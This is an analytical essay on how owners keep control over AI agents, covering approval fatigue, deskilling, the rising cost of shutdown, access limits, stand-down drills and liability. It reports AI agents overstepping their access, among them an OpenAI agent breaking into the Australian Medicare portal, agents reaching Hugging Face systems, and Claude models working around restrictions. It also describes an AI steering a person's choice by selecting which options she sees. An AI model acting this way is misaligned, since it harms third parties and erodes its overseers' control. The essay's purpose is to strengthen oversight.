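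A clearer test of human approval comes from a coding study in which an outside firm, working for Anthropic, hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they stopped about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more requests only about 5%. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was gathering evidence for a change it wanted to make. But even if a fairer test tripled the 5% rate, human approval would still be a poor safeguard.

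A low catch rate also makes approval less valuable to an owner. In the earlier trading example, a review cost $3 and saved $6 because it caught 80% of serious errors. If it caught only 13.6%, it would save about $1, less than it cost. Inattentive reviewing therefore gives the owner a good financial reason to abolish review, even where attentive reviewing would have been worth the money.

Users sometimes fail to catch an agent's mistakes partly because of how approval requests are worded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't tell users what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks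 routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. The figures cover only incidents, so they don't show how often automatic approval works well.

People pay more attention to questions they can judge. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. An owner might therefore get more useful oversight by asking a person to review a few plans than by asking them to approve hundreds of steps.

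Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks that having people repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions fails because of what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he gives the example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms she responds less reliably, and eventually misses a real emergency. He expects people who approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one and then, "pretty quickly", a poor one.

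Brandwine's employer has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but his account fits both the tester results and the way approval rules changed. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance. Anthropic changed the default two months later, bringing it closer to what many users were already doing.

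That change may well have made users safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The larger problem is that the people approving actions manually were tired and answering too many questions. The owner of a critical resource should consider having rested people answer a few good questions instead, and Anthropic didn't compare its automated check with that.

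*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep reviewers alert, such as moving them between tasks and matching them to work they understand. It also proposes tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it. An owner would need to look for such signs deliberately because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, reviewers can be overwhelmed long before anything visibly fails.

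### Blame without control

A person who accepts someone else's authority usually carries out a range of instructions without thinking hard about them. Management scholars call this range the zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that follow instructions and to people who accept an AI system's suggestions. A new operator in the grid company's control room might question every order the system prepares. After a year, she may question only the strange ones, and what she considers strange will depend on what the system has been recommending.

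Tomašev and colleagues want the system to make approval harder when a decision is risky or uncertain, for instance by asking the operator to write down her reasons. Routine actions would go ahead without interruption, because constant requests would tire her. This would probably help with dangers the system recognises, but it would do little about mistakes the system makes confidently, because it would class those actions as routine.

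Her employer may still have a reason to keep her signing, because she can take the blame for a bad order. If the system prepares 300 orders in an eight-hour shift, she has at most 96 seconds for each. If one of them causes a blackout, the log will show that she approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of AI decisions merely to take the liability.

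The arrangement is unfair to the operator and also dangerous, because managers who can blame her have less reason to ask whether she could have prevented the blackout. If they replace her, the next operator will have the same 96 seconds.

Brandwine would instead hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even when nobody approved the individual steps. At Amazon each agent has its own identity, so the log shows whether a person did something or an agent did it on their behalf. The Next Web reports that IBM has also called for human accountability throughout AI development and described the usual reliance on a human in the loop as "liability laundering".

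Holding the person who deploys an agent responsible, instead of the person who signs off, is an improvement if the deployer can choose the agent's task and permissions, because the deployer could then have prevented the harm. It is much less of an improvement if managers tell their staff to use agents whose limits the staff can't change. In that case, the company would have moved the blame from the person who signs off to the person who starts the agent, who also has little control over what it does.

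### Choosing what a manager sees

Even an alert operator with plenty of time can only choose from the options she is shown. Suppose there are ten ways to relieve an overheating power line, and the AI system shows her three. If the system favours one plan and can predict how she would rank all ten, it can show that plan beside two she likes less, and she will choose it without being pressured.

This works for any plan except her two least favourite, because those are the only ones without two worse plans to put beside them. In general, a system that shows *m* plans out of *n* can get her to choose any of the

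*n* − *m* + 1

plans that she ranks highest. With three plans out of ten, that means eight. If the system had to show eight plans, it could secure only her top three. Her formal authority is the same in both cases, but in the first she can do little more than rule out the plans she most dislikes.

An AI system that selects which plans an owner sees can influence her decision without deceiving her or having a goal of its own. If it always shows the three cheapest plans, its designer has already decided that cost matters more than wear on the equipment. An owner with little capacity to review plans will tend to prefer a short list because it takes less time to read.

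Commercial cooling shows how much of the selection an AI system can do. Every five minutes, the system built by Luo and colleagues samples 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, discards those it predicts will break a limit, and sends one to the equipment. No person could review all the rejected combinations. People at the site still have influence because they help decide the limits and what the system should minimise.

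An operator can recover some real authority by asking for options from elsewhere. Park cites Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), who found that rival advocates each give selective information, but that competition keeps them in check if the losing side can appeal. The grid company could ask a second system, or an engineer who hasn't seen the first system's options, for plans that the first system may have left out. A second system with similar training might leave out the same plans, so the engineer is the better safeguard as long as the company still employs one who knows the grid.

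### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle unusual cases and breakdowns, even though they learn to handle breakdowns by doing the routine work. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have the same effect, so that people would remain accountable for outcomes while losing the experience they need to step in when something goes wrong.

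A 2025 study of colonoscopies offers some direct evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues compared this rate at four Polish centres in examinations done without AI during the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

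| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

All 19 doctors were experienced. Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

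The study was observational, so it can't establish that using AI caused the fall. Patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the season or another change at the centres may have contributed. Doctors might also have used the software for the patients who worried them most, leaving patients with fewer adenomas in the unassisted group. A three-month comparison also can't show whether the doctors' skill would recover with practice or keep declining.

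The review found no other study that tested the effect directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a later trial, also describes the evidence as scarce. The Polish result is therefore preliminary, but it is worrying because these doctors had years of practice before the software arrived and still seemed to lose skill. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire that skill.

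To take back control from an AI, a grid company would have to rebuild more than its operators' skills. Once the company trusts the AI, it can dismiss some of its operators, who take their knowledge of particular lines and power stations with them. The company may also redesign its work around the AI. If the AI can rebalance the grid every few seconds, engineers can run the lines closer to their limits and connect more wind farms whose output changes quickly. A person as skilled as the operators of ten years earlier could then take over and still fail, because the grid would need adjusting faster than a person could manage.

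### The rising cost of stopping

MIRI's essay argues that each generation of AI becomes more expensive to remove than the last. In an invented example, the grid company is considering withdrawing control from its AI system because of new evidence that the system may be dangerous. The company would bear $2 billion of the damage from a major blackout.

| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving lost by withdrawing | $20 million | $60 million |
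| Yearly cost of hiring and training operators | $0 | $40 million |
| Total yearly cost of withdrawing | $20 million | $100 million |
| Extra yearly risk of a blackout at which withdrawing pays | 1% | 5% |

If the evidence suggested that the system added a 3% risk of a blackout each year, the company should withdraw control in the first year but not in the tenth. By then withdrawing would be more expensive, so its managers would need stronger evidence to justify it, even if they were no more reckless than before. The table also leaves out the danger of the changeover, when new operators would be learning to run the grid.

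The essay's example is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Once people are used to 200, the essay argues, a hospital that proposes to remove the AI is proposing to kill 100 patients a week who could have been saved, rather than to return to an acceptable past. The arithmetic is right, and a hospital should need a very good reason to accept that loss. The loss could be even larger if doctors have lost skills. If their results without AI had fallen by a fifth, as in the Polish study, the hospital would save only 80 lives a week after removing it, and 120 more patients would die each week.

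But the essay's conclusion that going backwards is "never acceptable" is too strong. Suppose all the hospitals in a country rely on the same system, and each week it has a 1% chance of an error that would kill a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a week, which is more than the number of lives 90 such hospitals would lose by removing it. The main difficulty is that the lives saved appear in the records every week, whereas the risk is an estimate that people can dispute. The example also leaves out partial removal. A hospital could take away the system's power to order treatment but keep its advice, and it might lose only a few of the extra lives saved.

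The essay's historical example is a proposal to stop everything at once. It recounts that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk. President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

Edison had opened his first commercial power station in New York only 49 years earlier, so the story shows how quickly a society can come to depend on a technology. But it is weak evidence that people wouldn't shut down a dangerous one. A tribute protects nobody, so even a small risk to life was a good reason to refuse. The essay admits that an existential threat would be a stronger motive, but fairly points out that a threat motivates only the people who believe in it. Yet in early 2020 governments closed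 large parts of their economies to slow a new virus, despite enormous cost and fierce disagreement. They did so after people had begun to die, which supports the essay's warning that a shutdown might come too late more than its claim that one wouldn't come at all.

The Edison story also has little bearing on a single owner. A grid company that wants to remove its own AI system needs operators who can do the system's work, but it doesn't need the agreement of the whole country or of anyone who doubts the danger.

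### When owners do go back

Companies sometimes reverse automation. In 2018, when Tesla was struggling to build its Model 3 car quickly enough, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. He said that Tesla's excessive automation was his mistake and that people were underrated.

Tesla had strong reasons to go back to human workers. Its machinery was visibly failing and losing the company money, and workers who could build cars were still easy to find. An owner whose AI system has run a grid well for ten years has none of these reasons, even if the system is misaligned. The Tesla case is therefore good evidence that owners abandon automation that disappoints them, but poor evidence that they would abandon automation that works well and might be dangerous.

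Owners also replace one AI system with another. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, for example, it already had a deal with OpenAI. Changing suppliers can help if one developer's system is faulty, but the work doesn't return to people, and their skills don't recover.

Taking control back from an AI system is much easier if the owner plans for it from the start. Luo and colleagues modified the building's control software so that it could switch safely between the AI system and the older rules. They alternated the two from day to day to measure the savings fairly, which also meant that the older method was never out of use for long. Google's data centres kept a similar fallback. In both cases the AI system had replaced rules, which a computer can store indefinitely, but a company that replaces people's judgement can't store it in the same way.

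The grid company can have its operators practise, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest giving people some work that an AI system would have done more efficiently. If the operators ran the grid by hand on one day in twenty, the company would give up about 5% of its saving, or $3 million in the tenth year. But it would not have to spend $40 million a year on hiring and training, so withdrawing control would become worthwhile at an extra risk of about 3% instead of 5%.

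The company would also have to keep paying enough operators, and their wages may be much of what it had hoped to save. Practice on a live grid could cause a blackout, so some of it would have to take place in a simulator. If the company has rebuilt the grid to run faster than people can follow, it would also have to keep a slower way of running it, with more spare capacity on the lines, and pay for that every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

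## Limiting what an AI system can reach

An owner that no longer approves each action can still limit what its AI system can access. The usual security rule is least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. In Understanding AI, Lee compares this to an office key that opens an employee's own door but not her colleagues'. Some coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, already work this way. Each copy runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer without access to the user's other files. A user who dislikes the result can delete the copy and start again.

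Least privilege restricts which decisions an agent may make, but not how independently it makes them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) also draws this distinction. An owner that follows least privilege may still be giving an agent control, but over much less than the whole resource.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose the grid company has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent matches each invoice to an order and a delivery note, then sends the money, about 300 times a day. The company sets these limits, with invented figures:

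| Limit | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | The agent has its own account and never uses an employee's. | It shows who acted, but stops nothing. |
| Permitted payees | The bank sends money only to approved suppliers. | The agent can overpay an approved supplier. |
| Delay | Payments above $5,000 wait 24 hours, and staff can cancel them. | Smaller payments leave at once. |
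| Spending cap | The agent can't send more than $50,000 in one payment by itself. | It can send many smaller payments. |
| Second approver | An employee must accept any payment above $50,000. | The employee may approve without checking. |
| Log | The bank records every payment where the agent can't edit the record. | Somebody has to read it. |
| Expiring credentials | The agent's digital key works for one hour. | An hour is enough for many payments. |

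These limits work only if the agent can't change them. A fraudster might send an invoice saying that a supplier has moved to a new bank. If the agent could edit the payee list, it might update the account number and pay the fraudster, using access that the company had properly given it. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. An employee should therefore control the list and phone the supplier before changing an account number.

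The agent might also pass some of its work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it hand over only the part of its access that the smaller task requires. An agent assigned to read delivery notes could open those notes but not make payments. For critical infrastructure, they also want access to last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate.

Broad permissions can cause problems even when nobody is attacking the system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. It found no real-world harm. An owner that grants access to the whole internet for a task that needs three websites is relying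 on the agent to work out which parts are off limits.

### When small actions add up

A limit on each action can fail when an agent takes many actions. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* gives a hypothetical example from Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the AI security company PromptHalo. An agent is allowed to refund up to $50 without human review. A customer who wants $500 asks for ten refunds of $50, and the agent can grant all ten.

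Chandoor proposes having software check the whole session for signs that somebody is avoiding the threshold, much as banks look for fraud. Capping the running total is simpler. If each customer can receive only $100 a month without review, a person reviews the third request. This doesn't require guessing what the customer intended, but an honest customer with three faulty products will also have to wait.

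The grid company has the same problem on a larger scale. At its usual pace of 300 payments a day, the agent could send $1.5 million in $5,000 payments without delay or approval. Suppose the company's genuine small bills come to $150,000 a day, and it caps these immediate payments at $200,000 a day in total. A faulty agent could then waste $50,000 a day while still paying every genuine bill. To waste more, it would have to leave suppliers unpaid, and they would soon complain.

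The cap should cover any 24-hour period, because if it resets at midnight, the agent can send $200,000 just before and another $200,000 just after. It should also cover all the company's payment agents together, because ten agents with separate caps could send $2 million. A cap only slows the losses, so if nobody notices a loss of $50,000 a day for a month, the total reaches $1.5 million.

A limit on an agent's total spending works well because money adds up. A power company could similarly cap how many megawatts of supply an agent disconnects in an hour. But two power lines might each be safe to disconnect alone and dangerous to disconnect together. Counting lines wouldn't identify the dangerous pairs, so someone would have to test the combined effect before the second line was disconnected. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with deliberate misuse, where an attacker divides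 a harmful project into tasks that look harmless until someone combines the results.

### Raising the limits on evidence

Owners will want to relax these limits as an agent proves reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, warns that combining autonomy with access to tools and systems creates openings for attacks and for failures that spread. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency recommends increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

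The more money the agent could lose, the more evidence the company needs. By the same arithmetic as for the simulated emergencies, 3,000 error-free payments would make the company fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. With immediate payments limited to $5,000, errors would cost at most about $5 per payment on average. To raise the limit to $50,000 without raising that figure, the company would need 30,000 error-free payments. At 300 payments a day, that would take 100 days instead of 10.

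This assumes that large payments are as easy to get right as small ones, and they may not be. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest separate credentials for each kind of work, so that a thousand correct payments for stationery wouldn't qualify an agent to buy transformers. The company could also have the agent prepare large payments for an employee to approve or reject, and count only those payments towards a higher limit.

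### A formula for adjusting authority

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns the raising and lowering of authority into a calculation that a firm repeats at every decision. The firm has a recommendation from its AI and another from a reference process that it has validated independently. It acts on a blend of the two,

*α* × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − *α*) × (reference recommendation),

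where *α* is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and *α* is 0.25, the fund puts in 50%.

The firm chooses *α* as follows:

1. It collects the inputs. The AI provides its recommendation, its stated confidence and a probability *q* for each state the market might be in. The firm adds the reference recommendation and the AI's record of reliability.
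2. It takes its previous beliefs about the market and adjusts them for how often markets change state. This gives a forecast *Π* for each state.
3. It updates the forecast with the AI's evidence by Bayes' rule. The new belief in state *i* is *b*(*i*) = *q*(*i*)*Π*(*i*) / Σ *q*(*j*)*Π*(*j*).
4. It calculates a risk measure, Belief-at-Risk, as *H*(1 + *D*)*C*. Here *H* is how uncertain the new beliefs are, on a scale from 0 to 1; *D* is how far they have moved since last time; and *C* is the loss the firm should expect, given those beliefs.
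5. It scores each permitted value of *α* and picks the best. The score is the expected gain, now and later, minus penalties for financial risk, for departing from the reference process, for the cost of intervening, and for *α* times Belief-at-Risk.

In an invented market with two states, calm and crisis, the firm thought yesterday that a crisis was 10% likely. A calm market stays calm 95% of the time and a crisis continues 80% of the time, so the firm's forecast for today is a 12.5% chance of crisis. The AI's evidence gives a crisis a weight of 70%, which raises the firm's estimate to 25%. If a crisis costs $10 million and a calm market costs $1 million, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 0.9 (assuming beliefs had been steady) to 2.9. Delegating is now more expensive, so the firm will probably reduce *α*.

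Dixon proves that, under some assumptions about future effects, a rise in Belief-at-Risk never increases the AI's authority if everything else stays equal. Authority also never falls when better evidence makes delegation more valuable, and it doesn't change when only the AI's stated confidence changes. These results follow closely from how Dixon built the score, so they show that the policy is consistent, not that an AI system deserves the authority it gets.

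Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets with four kinds of AI, 500 times each. The table gives average yearly growth.

| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the AI that failed, the policy cut the average worst fall in the portfolio's value from 35% to 12.5%, but with the perfect AI, it reduced growth by 2.8 percentage points a year. Dixon also compared it with five simpler rules, and it scored best in three of four settings. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly returned to the reference process did slightly better. The scores used Dixon's own measure of good governance, which probably favoured a policy designed around similar aims.

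In a replay of real market history using stored AI outputs, the policy raised the AI's authority from 26% to 76% as Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing whether authority moved in the right direction, not whether the portfolio made money, but an owner would still want to know why the results got worse when a better-informed AI had more authority. Dixon leaves tests on live systems and on several interacting agents to future work.

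If the AI might be misaligned, the policy's main weakness is that its third step uses the AI's own account of the market, even though the policy disregards the AI's stated confidence. If the AI in the example had assigned a 99% probability to a calm market, Belief-at-Risk would have fallen to about 0.02, and the AI would probably have gained authority. Its reliability record would get worse once the crisis came, but by then it might have done the damage. An owner could reduce this risk by taking the evidence for the third step from a source the AI doesn't control.

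Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework that also ties an agent's authority to its record. New or unreliable agents face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while agents with good reputations work with little intervention. The framework has no equation for how much authority an agent gets for its record, but it covers matters Dixon's policy leaves out, such as which accounts and tools an agent can use and what it may pass to other agents. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system cancels its credentials and those of every agent working for it.

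The grid company could combine the two approaches. It can't pay a blend of two invoices, but it could use *α* to set the agent's spending cap and cancel the agent's credentials after a serious warning. Dixon's policy also needs a working reference process to fall back on, which a company may no longer have if its experienced staff have left.

An agent's authority should also depend on current evidence. Eurasia Review's article proposes narrowing the agent's permissions when an important input becomes unreliable, and letting approvals expire unless somebody renews them on fresh evidence. A new model, tool or permission would require a reassessment before the agent's authority could grow, so the grid company's next model would not automatically get the last one's access.

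### Stand-down drills

An owner also needs to know that it can take access away. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that agents told to stop have lost access to systems and have stopped acting. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If the harness still works, the model can still use them even after it responds that it will stop.

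An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military case in which an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen confirms the suspension. But a second agent, which the system had given some of its work, keeps changing shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them.

In a drill, the grid company could order its payment agent to stop in the middle of an ordinary day. Staff would cancel the agent's credentials, those of any agents it had given work to, and every pending payment. They would then check the bank's records, because the agent's own report can't prove that it has stopped. Finally, they would pay the urgent bills by hand and decide separately whether to restore the agent's access.

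The company should time each drill from noticing a problem to confirming that payments have stopped, and plan around the slowest result rather than the average. If the slowest drill takes three hours, the 24-hour delay protects large payments as long as somebody notices the problem within 21 hours. A three-hour response would be too slow for an overheating power line. The article argues that where events move faster than people can respond, people must set the limits beforehand, and the AI must have no way to change them.

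Organisations often have plans for cancelling access that they have never carried out. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential in an organisation, and when staff last actually did it.

Groups of agents need to take part in the drill together, because drills with one agent at a time would miss how agents affect each other. One agent may stop while another still holds a copy of its task or credentials, and a third may treat the missing work as a fault and restart it. Agents can also do more together than any of them could alone. In July 2026, about 700 research agents that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and reached systems nobody had given them access to.

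### Where access limits fail

Limits on access slow an AI system down, and how much the delay matters depends on the resource. Suppliers usually wait weeks for their money, so another day hardly matters to them, but an agent that balances a power grid can't wait that long. If a company lets the agent change a power station's output by only 50 megawatts at a time and an emergency requires 80, the limit could cause a blackout. The company could raise the limit to 100, but then a faulty agent could do twice as much damage on an ordinary day.

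Owners can also loosen the limits, and will often have a reason to. If the payment agent reaches its $50,000 cap forty times at the end of each quarter and staff approve every payment, a manager will eventually suggest raising the cap. In Dixon's policy, the owner sets the penalty on Belief-at-Risk. Cutting it from 2.5 to 0.5 in the historical replay raised the AI's authority from 54% to 75%. An owner with a good AI would be tempted to do this, because the higher penalty greatly reduced the AI's return. Written settings at least leave a record of who changed them, and the company could require someone outside the payments team to approve any change.

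Many owners may not know what their agents can reach, and an IT department can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported by The Next Web, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than their IT departments could track. Two thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

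Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to reward agents that skip safety checks to save time or money. For some kinds of task, such as financial transactions, they want checks that nobody can skip. An owner can't guarantee this alone, because it can always change its own rules.

Finally, a capable system may get around the limits, as the agents did at Hugging Face. Lee expects ordinary access rules to be enough, and for an agent that pays suppliers he may well be right. But Eurasia Review's article also cites Anthropic's October disclosure that its Claude models had worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, but several of the incidents had happened in regular use rather than in tests. Least privilege is still worthwhile against such a system, because it puts more barriers in the system's way and gives staff more chances to notice. But an owner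 shouldn't connect a system to a critical resource assuming the barriers will hold, especially if most of the damage would fall on other people.

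## Liability and insurance

The trading firm in the earlier example bore half the damage from each serious error, and other people bore the rest. With 1,000 unreviewed decisions a day, those people lost an average of $7,500 a day while the firm earned $2,500. Liability law can make the firm pay for more of the damage it causes, which raises its loss share, *s*.

### How the loss share changes the choice

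With the other figures unchanged, the firm can expect these daily earnings.

| Loss share *s* | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $700 |
| 0.25 | $6,250 | $625 |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | $550 |
| 0.75 | −$1,250 | $475 |
| 1 | −$5,000 | $400 |

The firm earns more by letting its system trade without review when *s* is below about 0.63, and by reviewing every trade when *s* is higher.

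Full liability wouldn't necessarily end delegation, though. Suppose the firm's staff can identify the 100 decisions a day that account for half of all serious errors. If *s* is 1, the firm earns $700 a day by reviewing those and delegating the other 900. It earns $1,500 if it skips the 100 dangerous decisions and still delegates the rest. Liability therefore discourages owners from delegating decisions whose expected damage is greater than the gain, but not from delegating others. A trading firm can easily skip its most dangerous decisions, but a grid operator has to decide what to do about an overheating line.

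### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability makes an owner pay for the damage it causes no matter how careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent. Reviewing a trade costs $3 and prevents an average of $12 of damage, so a firm that skips review looks careless. If the firm objected that review would also mean 900 fewer trades a day, a court that counted everyone's losses should reject the objection, because each of those trades gains $10 but does an expected $15 of damage.

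If courts worked perfectly, the firm would choose to review under either rule. Without review, it would lose $5,000 a day under both. With review, it would earn $400 a day under strict liability and $700 under negligence, because under negligence a careful firm doesn't pay for the errors its reviewers miss. The victims of those errors would bear the $300 difference.

Courts don't work perfectly, and a negligence rule relies on them more because victims have to prove carelessness. If victims could prove it in only 60% of cases, the firm would earn $1,000 a day without review, compared with $700 with review. The standard of care may also fall. If people across an industry reviewed less and less, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, a court might accept unreviewed operation as normal practice. However, courts can also find that an entire industry has been careless.

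Strict liability avoids these problems, but it can discourage useful systems, because an owner may have to pay for all the harm a system does while receiving only part of the benefit. If an unreviewed trade earned the firm $10, was worth another $10 to other people, and caused $15 of expected damage, its total benefit would exceed its harm. The firm would still refuse to make it, because it would expect to pay $15 in damages and gain only $10. This objection is quite strong for a power grid, since preventing a blackout benefits millions of people who pay nothing extra for it.

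### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the grid company tells its payment agent to find a missing invoice. The agent breaks into a supplier's computers to look for it and does $150,000 of damage. Neither the company nor the developer that trained the model intended this. The table shows who would bear the loss under different rules. Where a court would have to split the loss, the shares are invented.

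| Rule and facts | Grid company | Developer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, nobody careless | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Negligence, company gave the agent needless access | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, company and developer both careless | $75,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, company careless and supplier left a password exposed | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability for whoever runs the agent | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
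| Strict liability for the developer | $0 | $150,000 | $0 |

An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employee broke the rules. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so a court would have to extend that principle to cover it. But a company probably couldn't escape liability just by blaming its agent. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, the New York attorney Joanna Smykowski doubts that a company can "simply say that the AI acted on its own".

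Making one party pay for everything weakens the other's reason to be careful. If only the developer pays, the grid company's *s* is zero, and it has no financial reason to restrict what the agent can reach. If only the company pays, the developer has to improve its model only as far as customers demand. The developer trains the model to respect limits and the company decides what access to give it, so both can prevent some of the damage, which is a good argument for dividing the loss. But they can shift the loss by contract, and a large developer can often insist on terms that leave most of it with the customer.

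The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. The directive protects only individuals, so a supplier that is a company couldn't claim under it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website run by Services Australia, which operates the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent. Nobody had given the agent control of anything on the site, so this is a case of an AI system taking access, but it is still a useful test of how much a company pays when its agent harms someone else, in this case the government.

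IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into the non-public part of the statistics service, where it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

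OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. At Victoria's health department, agents used an access key that had been left exposed. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the credentials came from a public mapping tool. At the national health and welfare institute, attempts to get past access controls failed. In a negligence case, a court might reduce the compensation for a victim that had left a key exposed.

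The intrusion happened on 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by writing to a public inbox. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, objects that the company had lobbyists and staff in Australia who knew how to reach ministers. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

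Ministers at first suggested that OpenAI might have broken Australia's law against computer intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about this. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) named unauthorised access to restricted data as a possible offence, but thought that fault would be very hard to prove. Such offences usually require a person who meant to get in and knew that they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's staff had asked for a spending figure, and the agent that broke in can't be a defendant.

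In November, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

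OpenAI did face other consequences. It published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notification in future and a review of the company's agent testing back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days.

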